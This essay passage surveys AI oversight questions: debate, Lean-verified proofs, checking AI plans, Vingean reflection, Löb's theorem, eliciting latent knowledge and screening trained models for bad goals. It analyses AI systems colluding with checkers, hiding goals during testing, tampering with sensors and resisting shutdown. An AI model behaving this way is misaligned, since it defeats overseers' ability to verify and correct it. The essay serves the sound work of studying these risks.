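People can be persuaded this way too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case to sway the reader. These devices moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical attempt might have less effect.

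### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can check much of their work without human judges. They can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer confirm that each step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. Someone who trusts Lean and knows that the proof assumes nothing extra can believe the result without following the proof, whether it came from an honest mathematician or an AI system that nobody understands.

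On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs.

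Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The statement should be "for every number *n*, there is a *p* such that *p* is a prime above *n* and *p* + 2 is prime." By mistake, they write "for every number *n*, there is a *p* such that **if** *p* is a prime above *n*, then *p* + 2 is prime." This is true whenever *p* is 4, because 4 isn't prime and so the condition never applies. Lean would accept the proof, although it has nothing to do with twin primes.

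A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which usually takes much less time than reading the proof. People also have to decide whether a result is new or important.

The manuscripts without Lean proofs need much more human work. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI withdrew three on 7 October because a sign error had broken an argument in one and affected two related papers. It revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems. A complete Lean proof would have exposed a sign error like this one.

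Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The papers can also be very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved but couldn't make sense of the paper.

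The average result in OpenAI's AI-written math papers took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result. Even if checking a result is easier than finding it for any one mathematician, people can still fall far behind a machine that finds results this quickly.

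### Plans for the real world

Yudkowsky goes further in point 30 of "AGI Ruin", his list for MIRI, and claims that checking an advanced AI's output first wouldn't make it safe to use the AI to save the world. By saving the world he means an act drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. His reason is again that such a plan would rely on things only the AI knows.

Christiano replied in 2022 that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argued that it doesn't fit experience in research and development, where he thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces most of its author's disagreement with him to his belief that checking is easier.

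The Lean proofs count against Yudkowsky's reasoning, though not directly against his conclusion. People can check a proof that depends on ideas they have never had, so an output that relies on an AI's discoveries can still be checkable. But nobody has shown that a proof could do what he means by saving the world, and most plans don't come with a formal statement of what counts as success.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to cut the average wait in its emergency department from four hours to two. The system provides a schedule and a simulation, and the managers confirm that the average falls to two hours. Then they discover that the plan sends complicated cases to another hospital. They add a rule against that, and the next plan discharges people too early. Like the silly proof about twin primes, each plan meets the standard as written. The managers know roughly what they want, but they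 would struggle to write it all down, and a certificate can't cover what they leave out.

People checking a plan don't have to write down in advance everything that would make it bad, since a doctor, for example, may recognise a bad plan on reading it. This is much of why checking works in ordinary research, and it supports Christiano's view. Checking works best when mistakes are accidental. Colleagues don't usually hide a flaw where they expect nobody to look, but a planner that wanted a bad plan approved might. Yudkowsky points out that people couldn't fully vouch even for the plans of a hostile human as clever as themselves.

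Christiano's rule seems right for work that people can divide up and test, such as a new drug or a piece of software, especially when a failed test does little harm. Yudkowsky is more convincing about a single act that nobody can try out or undo. He gives a reason to expect that people can't check such acts, but doesn't prove that they can never check one. Developers may also be able to ask for plans in a form that is easier to check, just as a programmer can write a program that obviously stops.

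### What transparency adds to checking

With full transparency, the managers would see the planner's reasons and rejected options along with the finished schedule. They might read that it had considered hiring two more nurses, estimated a wait of two and a quarter hours, and chosen to send patients elsewhere because that lowered the average further. They would learn what was wrong with their standard before any patient had to move. They would also know which option to ask about next, though the list couldn't show that the planner had thought of the best one.

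Transparency would also help with obfuscated arguments. Alice doesn't know which of her ranges contains a factor, so a reader of her thoughts couldn't find the false step. But if she has run the quick test herself, the reader would see that she knows the number isn't prime, and the judge could reject her argument for dishonesty without locating the false step. If she sincerely believed her claim, her thoughts would show no dishonesty, and the judge would still have to examine the argument.

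### Trusting the checker

A company that receives plans faster than people can check them may use another AI system to check them, but it then needs a reason to trust that system. Lean is a good checker to trust because it applies the same rules to every proof, and people can inspect the small program its correctness depends on. An AI checker can check the hospital's schedule, which Lean can't, but it may be as hard to understand as the planner.

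The mathematician in Information Age asked ChatGPT about one of OpenAI's high-profile results, and ChatGPT called it "a serious hallucination". We can't tell from that answer alone whether the proof or ChatGPT was wrong. Someone still has to check the proof or find out how reliable ChatGPT is on proofs of that kind.

Two AI systems might also cooperate against the people relying on them. In point 35, Yudkowsky argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could strike a bargain in which the checker approves a harmful design in return for a share of the gains. Debate depends on the two sides actually opposing each other, so such a bargain would defeat it. The experiments above don't test for this. A weaker checker may make a bargain less likely, but it may also miss more.

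Developers can test a checker by planting errors in plans and counting how many it finds. They can't conclude from this test alone that it would be as good at finding errors that only a better planner would think of.

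## Knowing the goal without knowing the moves

A club player who sits down against Deep Blue doesn't know where its pieces will go but can be almost sure of losing. On the Elo scale, the expected score of a player who is *d* points stronger than the opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A program 400 points stronger should therefore score about 91 per cent, and one 800 points stronger about 99 per cent. The opponent will probably find the second program's moves harder to guess but can be more confident about the result.

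Arbital calls this state Vingean uncertainty, where we are unsure of a smarter agent's next action but more confident of the outcome. This confidence is reassuring when the agent wants what we want. Someone who hires a grandmaster to finish their game can expect to win without knowing the moves in advance. But if a capable agent wants something harmful, we should expect the harm and may not be able to tell which of its actions will cause it.

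The agent also has to be able to reach its goal. Deep Blue can't win with only a king left. The observer in Bellot and colleagues' medical example knew exactly what the AI was trying to maximise, but not what it believed about the two treatments. If those beliefs were wrong, patients would do badly even though the AI's goal was good. So to forecast the outcome, we also need some reason to trust the agent's beliefs.

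We can predict a few things about a capable agent without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, note that more resources help with nearly all goals. We might expect an unfamiliar agent to gather money or computers, but we would need to know its goal to predict what it will do with them.

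### Approving a design without listing its choices

Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it against Kasparov without knowing its moves or his replies. As Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched and how it evaluated positions, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win. This kind of reasoning, about a system whose exact choices the reasoner can't predict, is called Vingean reflection. An AI system needs it to design a smarter successor or rewrite its own code. A chess player also uses it when deciding to think for another minute, because they don't yet know what they will think of.

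Transparency may therefore be most valuable for revealing the criterion by which a system chooses. Soares and Fallenstein want developers to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why that system will solve it. In chess, even understanding the problem took a long time. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because a position doesn't force any particular next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every line of play to the end and works backwards. No computer could do this, but programmers then knew what their programs had to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want a similar description for agents that act in the world.

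They also contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a war has to invent strategies that nobody listed beforehand. To approve the general, the engineers would need an argument that covers strategies they haven't thought of.

Suppose an AI system, the parent, wants to build a successor that acts only when it has proved that an action serves some goal G. The parent could reason like this:

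1. For every action the successor takes, it has first proved that the action serves G.
2. For every statement the successor proves, the statement is true.
3. So every action the successor takes serves G.

The parent concludes that every action the successor takes will serve the goal G, without identifying any particular action. If the parent had to work out the successor's choice in every situation, then by Vinge's Principle the successor couldn't be smarter than the parent.

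Step 2 causes trouble when the successor uses the same proof system as the parent, because the parent then has to prove that its own proofs are always right. By Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a system that can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" can already prove X. For example, a system that could prove all its own proofs right could prove "if I can prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", so it could also prove that 1 = 2. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes more generally that a proof system can't show its own proofs are reliable except for statements it can already prove.

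MIRI's researchers met this obstacle in their work on "tiling agents", which build successors much like themselves. An agent can sometimes justify activating a successor with a weaker proof system, but if each generation has to be weaker than the last, the successors eventually become useless. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to build an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed strength. It also discusses an easier case in which the second agent can think but not act, so the first only has to approve particular actions.

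MIRI's *New report* (2015) acknowledges that real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but defends the work by arguing that proofs were the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor. Logicians have kept looking for ways around the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that don't.

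Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, consider an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in one calculation. They prove that it would never strictly prefer to modify itself if its success depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. But they find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has chosen all its responses in advance never has to trust a later self it can't predict. They also have a theorem for agents that decide one case at a time, but it assumes much of the trust it is meant to explain. They call these results sketches and say that such theorems are still far from being useful as practical advice.

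People trying to approve an AI system don't have to work within its proof system, so Löb's theorem is mainly a problem for an AI that approves reasoning like its own. With today's neural networks, people can't complete step 1, because they don't know what criterion the network uses to choose.

### Goals that nobody wrote

Nobody writes a trained network's goal the way IBM's engineers wrote Deep Blue's criterion. Yudkowsky argues in point 16 of "AGI Ruin" that developers can't assume a network has the goal they trained it for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people don't pursue that as a goal, and many use contraception. A network might not even have a single, separate goal to find, only thousands of habits that apply in different circumstances.

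The best reply is that a forecast needs an accurate description of what the system steers towards, but doesn't depend on knowing where the network stores it. Arbital suggests looking for a short description that covers the consequences of an agent's past actions, then expecting similar consequences in future. If no such description fits because the system has no consistent aim, it may also be worse at carrying out a long harmful plan. It could still do harm, but less of that harm would come from clever planning towards a bad end.

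But past behaviour is weak evidence if a system has reason to hide its goal. A system that wanted developers to release it might behave well during testing regardless of what it planned to do afterwards. Yudkowsky argues in point 17 that developers have no general way to put a chosen goal into a network or verify that it is there.

Recent attempts to find objectives inside models, such as the exercise Amodei described and the experiment with Italian food and submarines, have mostly used objectives that researchers planted. Looking inside a model may not always be the best way to find what it conceals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Another language model,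 acting as auditor, tried to guess the secret using various techniques. The most effective technique was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue, which requires no access to its activations. These secrets were facts, though, and goals may be harder to elicit, especially goals that nobody planted.

### Goals in unfamiliar concepts

Suppose researchers find a goal inside a model and label it "keep customers satisfied". The model may instead be tracking whether customers stop complaining. Customers who stop complaining are usually satisfied, so the label will seem accurate until the model finds a way to block complaints.

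Soares and Fallenstein show that the problem can arise even with a much simpler goal. They imagine an agent whose goal is to increase the amount of diamond in the world, and define diamond by the arrangement of its atoms. If the agent comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, someone still has to work out which parts of that description count as atoms. They call this the ontology identification problem. An ontology is the set of things a description of the world refers to.

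*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) addresses the related problem of getting a model to report what it knows. It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted sensor readings people like. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine during a catastrophe. The model would "know" about the tampering because it would need that information to predict the images, but the images wouldn't show the tampering.

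People could train the model to answer questions as well. They might ask it 1,000 questions about whether a parcel is on a shelf, using only cases where they know the answer. Training could then produce either of two ways of answering:

- A direct translator reports what the model itself represents about the parcel.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera and reports that.

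Both get all 1,000 questions right. Then somebody takes the parcel and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The direct translator answers that the parcel is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains why better training answers don't solve this. If the answers are free of mistakes, they give the model no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they believe. (If they contain people's mistakes, they favour the simulator.)

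*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Anyone who reads a goal from a network's activations faces the same difficulty, because the label is a guess about how the network's concepts correspond to ours. The word "fake" in the Jacobian lens was ambiguous in this way.

Researchers can test a label on cases where only one of its two possible meanings applies. They could put a photograph in front of the camera and see whether the activations depend on the parcel or the picture. This would catch a mistaken label if they thought of the right test, but a capable planner might tamper with the camera in a way nobody had tried. The mapping could also turn out to be fairly easy. If different minds studying the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts, as some researchers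 expect, many labels will mean roughly what they seem to.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that exposes a model to oversight of varying quality during training, so that the model can learn how its behaviour should depend on the evaluator. At deployment, developers ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. The method draws on evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. It depends on the model correctly extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training, and people can't check that directly in the cases where they most need to.

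### What a known goal leaves out

We can know a system's goal exactly and still know little about how the system will reach it or what else will change along the way. Soares and Fallenstein retell a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program met the goal the researchers had set, but they could hardly have guessed that the circuit might stop working if somebody moved the computers.

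Someone who can read the whole criterion can still see what it leaves out. If the hospital's scheduling system from the previous section scores plans only by waiting time, we can predict that it may sacrifice anything else that matters to patients, even if we can't predict that it will transfer them to another hospital. The managers could then add a penalty for transfers before they ask for a plan, but they might still forget to add one for early discharges.

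Some side effects are predictable because they help with almost any goal. A capable robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". If we knew the goal and what it leaves out, we could predict such behaviour without knowing how the robot would do it. That knowledge would help much less with harms that nobody has thought of, as was once true of damage to the ozone layer.

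### Limits on what a system can do

A novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't knock over the board. Arbital uses this example to show that the same system can be beyond a person's grasp in one setting and easy to contain in another. The novice relies on a bound, a limit that holds whichever move the program chooses. Bounds are a second way to predict something without knowing the moves, and they can work even if nobody knows the program's goal.

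Useful bounds are harder to state for an agent that acts in the world. If an agent can only pick from ten prepared replies, its owner can read all ten beforehand, but if it can write any 100-word message from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages, too many to read. The owner can still be sure that the agent will only send text, but that isn't much of a limit, because text can persuade someone to do almost anything.

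A limit on the agent's own actions also doesn't limit what those actions lead other people to do. Suppose a company gives an agent an account with £500 and no credit. The agent can't spend more than £500 from that account, but it can persuade a customer to spend £5,000. To rule that out, the company would have to define improper persuasion. Soares and Fallenstein expect that penalising an agent for manipulation or deception would give it a reason to look for behaviour that falls just outside the definition.

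Even a bound on what a simple program can do depends on the hardware working as people think it does. In an Arbital thought experiment, a noughts-and-crosses program uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Nobody expects this of an ordinary program, but the oscillator experiment did produce an unplanned radio. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it acts on. The supposedly isolated agents that broke into Hugging Face also found a way to exchange messages.

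Developers can make bounds more reliable by giving a system fewer abilities, but this also makes the system less useful. Yudkowsky points out that a sponge would satisfy anyone who only wants an object that does nothing dangerous. Many useful systems fall between a sponge and an artificial general intelligence. For example, a program that suggests delivery routes doesn't need access to email, so a company can withhold that access with little loss of usefulness.

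### Whether finding a bad goal is enough

Christiano comes fairly close to the view that reading a system would remove most of the danger, though he focuses on its knowledge rather than its goals. In the abstract of a talk that Adrian Gerlach listed on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that eliciting a model's latent knowledge would go "much of the way" towards deploying powerful AI safely. He thinks this would hold even if it worked only in the easiest cases, where people can be fairly sure what the model knows and can put it into words. If people could get honest answers about what each plan would lead to, they could reject the bad plans without identifying the system's goal.

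In point 26 of the MIRI list, Yudkowsky assumes that researchers can see what is going on inside an AI while it is still too weak to kill everyone. If they find that it is planning to kill everyone, their company could refuse to run it, but he expects a competitor to destroy the world with its own system two years later. Knowing that a medium-strength system has a bad goal doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger one with a good goal.

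That's true, but developers could use such a discovery to choose between systems. They could train many models in different ways, discard those with bad goals and keep the rest. How well this works depends on how often training produces a good goal in the first place. Suppose a detector clears every model with a good goal but also clears, by mistake, 5 per cent of those with bad ones:

| Models with a good goal, before screening | Cleared models that have a bad goal |
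|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |

If half of all models turn out well, this detector removes most of the danger. If only one in a thousand does, nearly every model that passes is bad, and even with a perfect detector, developers would have to train about a thousand expensive models to get one they could use. Yudkowsky's position is closer to the last row. In point 21 he argues that failed predictions correct a system's false beliefs, but that nothing corrects a bad goal in the same way. People who expect ordinary training to give roughly the intended goal most of the time have much more to gain from a detector.

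Developers would also have to avoid training a model against the detector. Yudkowsky warns in point 27 that such training would partly teach the model to hide its bad thoughts. Developers could reduce this risk by using the detector only to decide which finished models to keep, but choosing from a very large number of models would still favour the ones that fool it.

Point 26 also assumes that a competitor would go ahead. Clear evidence that a model was planning to kill people might persuade other companies or governments to stop, particularly if they could repeat the test on their own systems. Yudkowsky gives reasons to doubt they would hold back for long: computing power and knowledge of how to build such systems keep spreading. Better interpretability can't settle how companies and governments would respond.
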